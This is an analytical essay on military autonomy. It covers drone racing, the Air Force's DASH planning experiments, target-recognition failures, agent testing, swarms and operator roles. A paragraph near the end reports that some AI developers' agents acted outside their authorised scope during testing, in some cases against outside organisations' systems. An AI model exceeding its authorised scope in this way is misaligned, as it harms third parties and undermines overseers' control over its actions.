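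The Air Force is preparing to test autonomy on more than one aircraft. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (EIN Presswire, 2026) reports that the X-62A will receive a radar and more computing power, and that a parallel test in April tried out safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that piloted flights and autonomy tests began in July 2026 on other F-16s modified for AI agents.

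### Racing against champions

Drone racing offers a clearer comparison with people than the X-62A flights, because the races are public and the first drone to finish wins. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes races between an autonomous quadcopter called Swift and three human champions. Each drone had to fly three laps through seven gates in order. Swift used only its onboard camera, motion sensors and computer, while the pilots steered by radio and watched video from their own drones. The pilots had a week to practise on the course.

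Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. Eight of its ten losses followed a collision with a gate or the other drone, so it rarely lost for lack of speed. It reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot, but its camera delivered fewer images per second than the pilots' cameras did.

Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that this result is narrow. Swift had learned only one course, and it needed its surroundings to look much as they had when the team collected its training data, so a change in lighting could make it fail. The human pilots could cope with such changes. They could also keep flying after a crash if the drone still worked, which Swift had not learned to do.

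In April 2025 a drone built by Delft University of Technology raced without some of the help that Swift had received. It won a competition in Abu Dhabi against other autonomous drones, then beat three former champions of the Drone Champions League in a knockout contest. According to the university, it carried a single forward-facing camera and reached 95.8 km/h. The team did not run the event, which makes the result better evidence than a win on a laboratory's own track. The drone still flew a marked course with gates of known shape, and nobody tried to hide the gates or shoot it down.

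### Machine-written battle plans

Flying rewards fast reactions, so a machine's success at it may not carry over to work that depends more on judgement. The US Air Force tested software on such work in 2025 in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. Companies built the software in about two weeks, and military staff worked on the same kinds of problem with and without it. The later experiments compared "courses of action", candidate plans that match aircraft, weapons and supporting forces to a task.

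The Air Force claimed that AI made planning seven times as fast in DASH-1 without adding errors. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that in DASH-2, human staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds. The AI tools were therefore about 400 times as fast per plan.

Accounts differ on how good those plans were. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that not all of them were viable and that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The Air Force Test Center's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, puts the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts Claude's caution with the enthusiasm of the press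 release.

Both could be right, because human planners make mistakes too, but at equal accuracy a faster planner produces more bad solutions in the same time. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and the Air Force mentions one case in which 70 percent of recommendations were valid. If 70 percent of 6,000 solutions were valid, about 1,800 would be invalid, far more than a human staff could write in an hour or a commander could check.

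DASH-3, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, produced the strongest result for machines. American, Canadian and British personnel faced problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, the official account, says that people took about 19 minutes to plan and that 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The best AI tool took less than a minute, and 97 percent of its plans met that standard.

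These percentages come from an uneven comparison. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training and put them under time pressure (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026). Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants also lacked the classified networks and data they normally used.

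Both sides received about 20 pages of background, including tables of how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a target. People forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form that its software could use. This was legitimate, but in a war someone would have to repeat the work whenever the information changed. The simulation also lacked weather, so staff added its effects by hand, for example by declaring an airfield closed.

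The 97 percent figure also comes from the best of several tools, while the 48 percent figure covers the human participants in general. A fairer test of expertise would compare the best tool with the best human team on problems the team had trained for. DASH-3 does show that software with well-prepared data can outperform ordinary staff on unfamiliar planning problems, which is useful because staffs in a real war will also face them. But writing courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

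The 2026 experiments have tested longer parts of the process. In May, three programs from different companies worked in sequence. The first identified what was happening, the second matched available forces to it and the third wrote plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes an air battle manager who said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time it had previously needed for one. The analysis was still under way, so it is not known how many of the plans would have worked.

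Another DASH event followed in July. Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) says that participants built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes the workload data researchers collected but does not compare human and machine accuracy, so the DASH-3 percentages remain the best public evidence.

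### Language models as staff officers

The Air Force has not said which DASH tools used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, but Ohlund warned that such models may not know military jargon and acronyms. In *COA-GPT*, an earlier study, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave a language model military doctrine and a mission description in text and images, then asked it for courses of action. A person could then request changes in ordinary language. The resulting plans then ran in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II.

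The language model produced plans faster than the reinforcement-learning programs it was compared with, and Goecks and Waytowich judged the plans strategically sound. The comparison was with other software, so it does not show whether an experienced staff would have written better plans. The test also took place in a game, which has fixed rules and units whose abilities the program can look up. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), a US Army group that includes Goecks and Waytowich, still treat rapid machine planning as a future capability and describe only hypothetical ways for commanders to use it.

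In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to use AI agents to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. An agent here is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing which sources to consult and which tools to use.

### Recognising a target

Military plans depend on information about the enemy, and much of that now comes from software that finds objects in images. Finding objects is harder than following a vehicle that a person has already marked, as the Ukrainian guidance modules do. Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Manson, 2024) gives one of the few public comparisons between such software and soldiers. Personnel of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time, while the Maven system was correct about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow.

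These figures are more than two years old, and newer software is probably better, but they still show how performance falls. Snow covers the edges and colours that a program has learned to associate with a tank, and changes the background. Unfamiliar terrain can also reduce performance, because a program that has mostly seen tanks on sand may rely partly on the sand to recognise them.

A change in viewing angle can be enough to make a targeting program unreliable. Tucker (2021), in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, describes an experimental program that had learned to find a missile in images taken at a slant. When the Air Force used it to find several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time. The program still reported about 90 percent confidence, so an operator who relied on that number would have had no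 warning of the errors.

An enemy can also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Scharre (2023), in *Four Battlegrounds*, describes how engineers spent six days training a DARPA system to detect people by having US Marines walk around in front of it. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted, one disguised himself as a fir tree, and two hid under a moving cardboard box that a human sentry would have noticed at once.

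A program can become less useful in a new place even if its accuracy stays constant. Suppose it detects 90 percent of tanks and mistakes 1 percent of other vehicles for tanks. Among 100 tanks and 100 other vehicles, it flags 90 tanks and one other vehicle. In a region with 10 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles, it flags 9 tanks and 20 civilian vehicles, so more than two thirds of the vehicles it flags are not tanks. An accuracy figure from a test range is therefore of little use in a town unless the user also knows what share of the vehicles there are tanks.

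### General models and long tasks

General-purpose AI models have improved so quickly that some readers may expect them to overcome these limits soon. METR, which measures what AI models can do, tracks their progress with a "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent.

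By May 2026, METR's time horizon estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. This is strong evidence that general models can now do work that takes a skilled person more than a working day. The evidence comes almost entirely from software work, such as writing and repairing programs, training AI models and finding security flaws. These tasks have clear goals and answers that a computer can check, and a model can usually try again after a mistake. A staff officer planning an attack has incomplete information, faces an opponent who is trying to deceive them, and may discover an error only after people have died.

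The 50 percent threshold is convenient for comparing models, but a model with a 16-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks of that length. The tasks it completes 99 percent of the time would be much shorter.

### Whether a test predicts behaviour in war

Agents built on such models also make it harder to learn from testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and finds that they rest on eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken. One is that testers can define the range of possible behaviour well enough for a sample to represent it. An agent that chooses its own sources partly creates the conditions under which it works, so testers cannot easily list those conditions in advance. An agent with memory may also behave differently a week after its test, even if nobody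 has changed the software.

Errors can accumulate because each step depends on the result of the one before. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and never corrects itself, it completes 50 steps without an error only about 60 percent of the time. A good agent would do better because it catches some of its mistakes, but success on single steps is still poor evidence that an agent can complete a whole mission.

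Richard and colleagues conclude that test results for these systems do not justify broad claims about how they will behave in service. They think testers could still support narrower claims, for example that a system works within a defined type of mission, or that its results vary by a known amount between runs. Their review covers agents and excludes simpler software such as conventional image recognisers. Testers can examine that software with established methods, but they still need to collect enough images of conditions and objects such as snow, deserts and ambulances.

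### Tasks against the four meanings

In the table, "met" means that a machine did at least as well as the people it faced in a public test, and "unmeasured" means that no such test has settled the question.

| Task | Average person, fixed task | Expert, fixed task | Changing conditions | Rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated one-on-one dogfight | Met | Met, against one pilot | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
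| Live dogfight in the X-62A | Unmeasured, because officials did not say who won | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
| Intercept using a live infrared sensor | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
| Drone racing on a marked course | Met | Met | Not met in 2023, unmeasured since | Unmeasured |
| Writing courses of action from prepared data | Met by the best tool in DASH-3 | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
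| Recognising tanks in images | Not met in figures from 2024 | Unmeasured | Not met in snow | Unmeasured |
| Software tasks that take a skilled person about 16 hours | Partly met, with about half completed | Partly met, with about half completed | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |

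## Whether more autonomy requires human-level AI

Machines have mostly matched people on fixed tasks, and few public tests show how they cope with changing conditions or rare cases. If armed forces could delegate work only to machines that perform like people, they would have to stop roughly where they are. The argument for such a limit has four steps:

1. Armed forces will remove people from more functions, such as steering, searching and choosing targets.
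2. In complex, contested settings, those functions include handling events that nobody foresaw.
3. Only a system near human level can handle the unforeseen.
4. Therefore, further autonomy requires near-human AI.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is too broad. The premises show at most that armed forces need near-human AI for functions that involve unforeseen situations and that no person can help with. Autonomy could still expand considerably in other functions.

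The word "handle" is also vague. A driver who meets an unexpected roadblock may have to work out who built it and whether it is safe to stop. A reconnaissance drone that meets something unexpected may only need to fly home. An army that sent ten attack drones may accept losing one to a surprise. Much of the disagreement is about whether a military job requires the machine to understand a surprise, requires it only to withdraw, or can tolerate its loss.

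### Official versions of the argument

The strongest official version of the claim that more autonomy requires human-level AI is true by definition. *JDN 2/11* (2011), a British Ministry of Defence doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, said that autonomous systems must achieve "the same level of situational understanding as a human". It classed machines that follow rules without such understanding as "automated", however complex the rules, and concluded that no unmanned aircraft in service or development was autonomous. This definition does not determine what armed forces can delegate to a machine, since an aircraft that found and bombed targets unaided could still be "automated".

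The ministry has since withdrawn the note, according to its web page *The UK approach to unmanned aircraft systems (JDN 2/11)*, but its 2017 doctrine kept the requirement to understand "higher-level intent". In 2018 the ministry signalled some flexibility about the definition. *Shifting definitions* (2018), a briefing by the British campaign group Article 36, attributes this shift to pressure from civil society and members of parliament, especially a House of Lords committee on AI.

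American officials have defined autonomy more loosely, so their version of the argument is a claim about what machines can do. The Pentagon's research office, ASD(R&E), wrote on its web page *Autonomy* in about 2012 that the next generation of autonomous systems was still too fragile for complex and uncertain environments, so people had to deal with the unexpected. To become more autonomous, machines would have to understand their surroundings in light of the commander's intent.

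The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a study by its chief scientist's office, calls most automation "brittle" because it works well in the situations its designers planned for and needs a person in all the others. Better engineering does not simply eliminate those other situations, since more complex hardware has more ways to fail, more complex software has more bugs, and an enemy creates situations the designers never considered. The study describes autonomy in terms close to a human standard, as a machine's ability to carry out broad orders in circumstances nobody fully anticipated, much as commanders expect intelligent people to do.

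These officials did not conclude that machines should replace people. Mica Endsley, then the Air Force's chief scientist, wrote in the preface that the service was not "attempting to design the airman out of the equation". The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Pentagon independent advice, had taken a similar position three years earlier in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The board wrote that the true value of unmanned systems was "not to provide a direct human replacement". They were useful because they could watch without tiring, enter dangerous places and react faster than people.

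The board also criticized ranking machines by "levels of autonomy". A single drone can have a lot of autonomy in one function and none in another, whereas such a ranking suggests that machines progress toward roughly human intelligence as they gain autonomy. The board added that there are no fully autonomous systems, "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers". A soldier, however intelligent, has only as much freedom to act as a commander has delegated, and the same is true of a machine. A sensible commander will consider how intelligent the machine is, but that is a separate question from how much to delegate.

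The Defense Science Board (2016) returned to the subject in a longer study and almost entirely rejected the four-step argument's conclusion. It wrote that engineers could build valuable systems with a limited scope without solving general intelligence. It also expected autonomy to be most useful in new missions, more than in jobs that machines took over from people. Still, the board thought significant capabilities would come from machines that could infer what a commander wanted and handle situations that neither designer nor operator had foreseen.

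*Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019), the second volume of the Air Force study, was more ambitious. It recommended systems that could change their own tasks as the situation required and work as a subordinate, peer or supervisor to people and other machines. A machine that supervised people well would need many of the qualities of a good officer. But this was a goal for designers, and it doesn't imply that simpler machines are useless.

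All these documents predate the current generation of AI, so their estimates of what software could do are out of date. Their point about complexity and enemies is less dated, because more capable machines are also more complex and must still operate against enemies.

### Whether people have to leave

Armed forces can add autonomy while leaving the difficult tasks to people. In 2012 the Defense Science Board found that the American military was underusing functions that already worked, including automatic take-off and landing, route planning and flying home after losing the radio link. It blamed poor design, badly coordinated research and the rush to send equipment to war before anyone had worked out how to use it. The military could therefore have used much more autonomy at the time with existing AI.

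Military systems may not be able to avoid the need for human-level AI by doing only the routine work and having a person take over when they get into trouble. Companies often divide work this way. The Defense Science Board noted in 2016 that they can automate the easy parts of a job and leave the rest to people for as long as that is cheaper, but it warned that relying on people in this way in contested environments "may prove challenging (or impossible)".

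In Ukraine, jamming tends to cut a drone's link to its operator just as the drone reaches the enemy. *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (Murphy and Shields, 2012), a briefing by the two chairs of the board's first study, noted that American forces were operating unmanned systems in "relatively benign conditions". People could supervise those systems partly because the enemy did little to stop them, so the earlier American record is less reassuring than it looks. The best point in favour of the four-step argument is that a stronger enemy creates more surprises, and a distant operator can help with fewer of them.

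### Narrowing the task

A commander who cannot keep a person in contact with a machine can instead give it a more predictable task, usually by limiting the area it may search, the time it may spend there and the type of target it may attack.

A simple model shows how much it can help to limit the area and time a machine searches. Suppose that civilian objects the machine could mistake for a target turn up at a rate of r per square kilometre per hour. A machine that searches an area A for a time T will meet rAT of them on average, and if they turn up independently, the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − e^(−rAT). With an illustrative r of 0.05, a drone that searches ten square kilometres for two hours has a 63 percent chance of meeting at least one. If it searches one square kilometre for 12 minutes, the chance is about 1 percent. Restricting the machine to targets such as air-defence radars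 lowers r itself, because very few civilian vehicles transmit like one, whereas many look like an army truck.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on American F-16s is an extreme case of narrowing that is already in service. It constantly checks whether the jet is about to hit the ground and calculates possible escape paths. If a crash is imminent, it takes control at the last possible instant, pulls the jet clear, levels the wings and returns control to the pilot. The U.S. Air Force gives this as an example of full autonomy, which it defines as control over a function without human guidance or the ability for a human to intervene. The system has no information about the mission and needs none, because avoiding the ground doesn't involve countering an enemy's deception and almost any recovery is better than a crash.

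Enemies make most military tasks harder to narrow. The Defense Science Board pointed out in 2016 that companies can often arrange an environment, such as a warehouse, to suit their machines, while armed forces usually have to operate in the one they find. A commander can limit a machine to a small box on the map but can't control what else enters that box. An enemy who learns the rules can move the real targets out of the box or put decoys and civilian vehicles inside.

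A small box is also less useful. If tanks scatter after a sighting, a drone confined to the original square kilometre will often find nothing, but a wider search will expose it to more unexpected situations. Narrowing works well for radars, warships, incoming missiles and fixed sites, but rather badly for mobile forces among civilians. It also shifts part of the judgement that step 2 assigns to the machine to the person who draws the box before launch. This is an improvement only if that person has good information about the area.

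### Recognising the unfamiliar

A machine could also respond safely to a surprise without understanding it, as long as it detects that the situation is unfamiliar. In 2016 the Defense Science Board wanted autonomous systems to detect when they were operating outside their design limits and to warn the people and machines working with them. If its communications link is down, a drone could fly home instead.

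This requires much less than human-level understanding, but it is still difficult. The Air Force program that mostly failed to recognise missiles from a new angle still reported high confidence. Some jobs also have no safe default. An interceptor that does not attack an incoming missile has failed, and a ground robot carrying a wounded soldier cannot stop under fire. If attack drones turn back when they detect something unfamiliar, an enemy can protect a tank by making it look unfamiliar.

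### Replacing skill with numbers

Step 3 assumes that each machine has to cope with whatever it meets. An army with enough cheap machines may need only one of them to get through. Suppose that each drone has a 20 percent chance of destroying a target, and that whatever defeats one drone has no effect on the others. Each then fails with probability 0.8, and all ten fail with probability 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

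1 − (1 − 0.2)^10 ≈ 0.89.

Four such drones, each with a 20% chance of success, have about a 59% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.8^4 ≈ 0.59), which is better than one attack by an expert who succeeds half the time. The batch succeeds even though none of the drones has learned to handle unforeseen events, because those events do not stop all of them.

In 2016 the Defense Science Board proposed swarms of hundreds or thousands of simple, identical machines that would work on this principle. It compared them to fire ants, which follow a few simple rules to link their bodies into a floating raft. In one of its examples, small quadcopters with radio sensors wait on the ground across a contested area. When one detects an enemy transmitter nearby, it flies into the transmitter and explodes. If the signal stops first, the quadcopter lands and waits again, on the assumption that another has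 already hit the transmitter. The drones don't need to communicate with each other, so jamming has little effect on them.

Another proposal was to attack a forward refuelling point with small aircraft that come down roughly at random within a defined area. Enough of them would hit something important because fuel and ammunition are exposed there. The board found that most Pentagon swarm projects were instead pursuing the harder kind, in which varied, sophisticated machines constantly exchange information. It admitted that simple swarms are hard to predict too, both in how thousands of machines following simple rules will behave together and in whether their behaviour will help the mission.

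### Shared faults and accumulated mistakes

The 89 percent figure depends on the drones failing independently, but identical machines often fail together. They may share a software bug, a jammed frequency or a camera that cannot see through fog. Suppose a shared fault disables the whole batch 30 percent of the time, and each drone has its 20 percent chance of success only in the remaining 70 percent. The batch then succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.89, or about 62 percent, and adding more drones cannot raise this above 70 percent.

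The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of drones. If each drone has a 2 percent chance of hitting a civilian object, the chance that at least one of ten does so is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent. The inputs in these calculations are all illustrative and are meant to show how the results change with the size of the batch.

| Number of drones | At least one destroys the target | Same, with a shared fault 30% of the time | At least one hits a civilian object |
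|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 14% | 2% |
| 5 | 67% | 47% | 10% |
| 10 | 89% | 62% | 18% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% | 33% |

Going from ten drones to twenty raises the chance of success by about 10 percentage points if the drones fail independently, and by about 7 if they can share a fault. It also raises the chance of hitting something civilian by about 15 points. Beyond some batch size, adding drones therefore does more harm than good, and that size is smaller for an army that cares about civilians.

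The army could reduce the risk by launching the drones one at a time and stopping after the first success. With the same figures and no shared fault, it would use four or five drones on average, and the chance of hitting a civilian object would fall from 18 percent to about 8 percent. But a person or machine would then have to check whether the target is destroyed, which again requires a working link or good recognition.

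The civilian column also assumes independence, but shared errors would affect it differently. If all ten drones make the same errors, the chance of any civilian strike in a batch is only 2 percent, but when one happens, all ten attack the same bus after mistaking it for an army truck. The average number of drones that hit civilian objects is 0.2 per batch in both cases, so it does not distinguish occasional single errors from a rare mass killing.

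Using more robots can therefore make up for less skill where one success is enough and failures do little harm, as in an attack on an isolated radar. It doesn't help where every action has to be right. If each robot misjudges a surrendering soldier 2 percent of the time, a hundred robots have the same error rate as one, and more opportunities to make the mistake.

I think a weaker version of the four-step argument is still correct. A machine needs something close to human judgement when its task can't be narrowed, no person can intervene in time, it has no safe default and each mistake is serious. Clearing houses in a defended town meets all four conditions, but most of the jobs that armed forces have automated so far do not.

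### Why human level may not be enough

The goal in the four-step argument is human-level performance, but there are reasons for armed forces to demand more from a machine than from a person. Some critics of autonomous weapons have moral objections that better performance might not answer. Practical problems would also remain even if a machine matched a trained soldier on every test.

Even if robots err no more often than soldiers, identical robots may be riskier because they tend to make the same mistakes at once. Suppose 1,000 soldiers and 1,000 identical robots each make the wrong decision in 1 percent of situations. The soldiers differ in training, eyesight and temperament, so when they all face the same situation, roughly ten get it wrong. The robots run the same software, so if they receive nearly the same sensor data, they will tend to be all right or all wrong. An army can usually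 absorb ten bad decisions but may not survive a thousand at once.

An error rate from a test describes the situations that the testers chose, but in a war the enemy chooses many of the situations. Suppose that each disguise for a vehicle has a 1 percent chance of fooling a recognition program. An enemy who tries 300 different disguises has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that works, and can then put it on every vehicle. Captured drones would make the search easier, because the enemy's engineers could test disguises on them in a workshop. Human sentries also fall for tricks, but a trick that fools one sentry may not fool the next. The U.S. Air Force considered it a significant advantage in war that people can act in ways an enemy cannot predict.

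Hacking poses the same problem. In 2016 the Defense Science Board recalled a demonstration in which attackers took over a Jeep's control systems, and asked readers to imagine the same attack on hundreds of vehicles at once. An enemy would have to persuade or deceive hundreds of human drivers one by one.

Armed forces could protect themselves by running several different programs, so that one error or trick would not defeat them all. But this makes the systems harder to manage and test. The 2015 Air Force study listed managing systems that have "learned different lessons" among the problems with machines that learn. Each version also needs its own tests, so ten programs need about ten times as many trials as one. Identical machines are easier to fix, because engineers who find a fault can correct it in every copy with one update. Whether copying helps or hurts overall depends largely on whether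 engineers or an adversary find the fault first.

A capable system may also exceed its orders. In 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their agents had acted outside their authorised scope during testing, in some cases against the computer systems of outside organisations. These were software agents, not weapons, so the incidents are weak evidence about how a Phalanx gun or a drone that follows a marked truck would behave. They are more relevant to the kind of machine the four-step argument calls for, which receives a goal and works out how to reach it. Such a machine can do a task very well using a method that nobody approved.

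Military planners have made demands that can conflict. In 2016 the Defense Science Board wanted machines to infer a commander's intent and adapt in ways nobody had programmed, but it also insisted that only people should be able to change the mission's parameters or the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders about when it may use violence. A machine in a situation its orders don't cover has to work out what they would have meant. If it guesses wrong, its commander may see disobedience even though the machine was acting on its reading of the commander's intent. The board gave an example from civil aviation in the 1990s, when flight computers sometimes tried to climb away for another attempt while crews were trying to continue landing. Such conflicts caused several crashes, although the computers were far from human level.

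Human subordinates exceed their orders too. Armies manage this with training, discipline and punishment, and by promoting people slowly enough to learn whom they can trust. A machine that matches a soldier at finding targets may not respect boundaries as reliably as a good soldier does, so armed forces have to test for that separately. They can also impose limits that do not depend on how the machine interprets its orders. For example, they can send out a drone with only 20 minutes of battery, or without a warhead.

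## How the operator's job changes

A person can fly a military machine by hand, approve its attacks, supervise several machines at once, give a machine a mission, or maintain it. Each role needs different information and skills, and one soldier may fill more than one in the same attack. A Ukrainian FPV pilot with a guidance module, for example, flies the drone by hand most of the way and then approves the target that the software will follow.

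### Five roles

An operator who controls one machine by hand decides everything about its movement, from the route to the point of impact. An FPV pilot sees only the drone's video, which is often delayed and full of static, and needs quick hands and long practice. People still fly most drones in the war in Ukraine this way.

An operator who approves each engagement mainly decides whether to attack a target that the machine is tracking or recommending. The screen might show a truck with a box around it and the software's confidence score. Steering skill matters less than recognising what is in the box, remembering the rules of engagement and knowing when the software tends to be wrong. Pilots fill this role whenever they lock a drone on to a vehicle.

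A person supervising several machines can stop any of them and decides when to step in. Most often the right decision is to leave them alone. Nobody can watch live video from every machine, so the supervisor usually sees a map with symbols, status readings and alerts. The skill is noticing when one machine behaves oddly and working out why while the others carry on. Air-defence crews have done something similar for decades with Aegis in its automatic setting, though they watch one system deal with many targets. For groups of aircraft, the role exists mostly in tests. Ceder (2026), in *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning*, mentions a US Navy programme that has operated more than one stand-in aircraft at a time.

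A commander can also state an aim, an area and some limits, and leave the machine to work out the rest. The commander then makes the important decisions before launch, about what kind of target to look for, how long to search and what to leave alone. The commander sees a map, any intelligence about the area and perhaps a proposed route, but may see nothing after launch. Crews of the radar-hunting Harpy have worked like this since the 1990s. In September 2026 Navy personnel wrote a plan for an MQ-20 Avenger, a jet-powered drone, sent it to the aircraft and watched it carry out the instructions. According to Ceder, the plan set out what to do and when. The aircraft had little to interpret, so the test was closer to following a script than to pursuing an aim.

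The skill in this kind of command is giving orders that nobody can misunderstand, and armies already have a procedure for checking that human subordinates understand them. Madison and colleagues, who are US Army researchers, describe two kinds of meeting before a mission. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent, which is the outcome the commander wants. In a back briefing, they explain their routes, formations and risks in detail so that the commander can correct them. The researchers link a 2003 friendly-fire incident at Nasiriyah, Iraq, in which an American A-10 aircraft attacked a Marine unit, to units relying on radio instead of meeting face to face. A machine can similarly display its planned route and target list. But a program can repeat an order perfectly and still carry it out differently, so a commander learns more from how it behaved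 on similar missions.

Other people keep the machines working. They decide which images to use in training, whether an update is safe to install and whether a damaged drone can fly again. They work from test results, error logs and broken parts, and need some mix of programming, electronics and statistics. Their choices also affect whom a weapon attacks, because the images they label as trucks determine what the software will treat as a truck. This role exists wherever drones do, and it can require many people. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, wrote that hundreds of people, from analysts to mechanics, supported each drone mission at that time.

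### The fighter pilot and the uncrewed wingman

The US Air Force is preparing to have its fighter pilots also command uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). The jets are nicknamed "loyal wingmen", after the pilots who fly alongside a formation's leader. The service has ordered two designs, General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury, and hopes to field them around the end of the decade (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). F-22 Raptor pilots will be the first to direct them from the air. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* gives targets of 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 in all.

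In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed one YFQ-44A prototype drone in flight. The pilot sent broad tactical instructions, which software aboard the drone turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force has described those tasks only in general terms. BoltFlight's *U.S. Air Force Demonstrates F-22 and MQ-20 Avenger Manned-Unmanned Teaming*, an undated account on a little-known site, lists the tasks in a similar drill as flying between waypoints, patrolling an area and following a sequence for engaging an airborne threat. If that is typical, the pilot hands over the steering and most of the short-range planning but still chooses where the drone goes and what job it does there.

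The pilot or another person also still decides whether to fire. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026) quotes an Air Force statement that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that an operator keeps command of the aircraft at all times. Taken literally, this means a drone that loses its radio link cannot attack, however good its software is. The Air Force would then have to protect the link against jamming. Ukrainian drone makers have found this so hard that they moved control of the last part of the attack onto the drone itself.

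A YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile for the first time in July 2026, over the Mojave Desert. The missile was inert and the target digital, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026), though the Air Force calls it a live-fire test. Earlier flights had checked how the aircraft handled with a missile attached and whether it carried out an operator's commands precisely in a simulated environment (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*). The YFQ-42 has since launched the same type of missile from its internal bay (Singsit, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, 2026).

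The Air Force has tested parts of the job separately, with an operator ordering a missile launch and a fighter pilot directing manoeuvres. In early December 2026, two prototypes of each drone design flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed aircraft. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) quotes Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, whose unit is preparing the drones for service, as saying in September that the exercise would be the first live run through the whole chain of steps. He expected to learn whether pilots come to trust the drones, and simpler things, such as whether the "target" button works.

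Flying one aircraft while directing another may be the hardest part of the job. In an October 2025 test funded by General Atomics, an F-22 pilot commanded an MQ-20 through a tablet in the cockpit. According to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*, Michael Atwood, a General Atomics vice president who had flown in a jet with a tablet himself, found it "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone use its weapons and keep track of a second aircraft. John Clark, then head of Lockheed Martin's development division, said in 2024 that tablets might be the quickest way to start experimenting but not the final answer.

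In December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, said the mental load was already overwhelming operators and that connecting everything risked "drowning people in the data". He wants the pilot's choices to feel as simple as using a phone. A simple display would probably help, but software would have to filter out some information, and a pilot approving a shot could judge only what was left on the screen. The Air Force has not decided how many drones one pilot will direct.

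### The Ukrainian drone crew

A Ukrainian FPV crew usually includes a pilot and someone who prepares the drone and its explosive charge. Another crew often uses a reconnaissance drone to find the target and film the result. Guidance modules change the end of the flight but leave nearly all of this work in place.

Suppose a drone flies ten kilometres at 60 km/h and the module takes over for the last 500 metres. The module flies for 30 seconds of the ten-minute flight, or 5 percent. It makes the pilot's job easier to learn but hardly any shorter. A pilot who turned to the next drone at lock-on could fly only about 5 percent more attacks.

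The pilot also has to make the last firm decision earlier. A pilot who steers by hand can turn away until the final second, as long as the video feed lasts. With the module, the pilot has to judge the target half a minute before impact, and in that time a targeted truck may pull up beside a bus. Users of the TFL-1 module can still move the aim point while the link works, but they use the module where they expect the link to fail, so it is safest to treat the lock as final.

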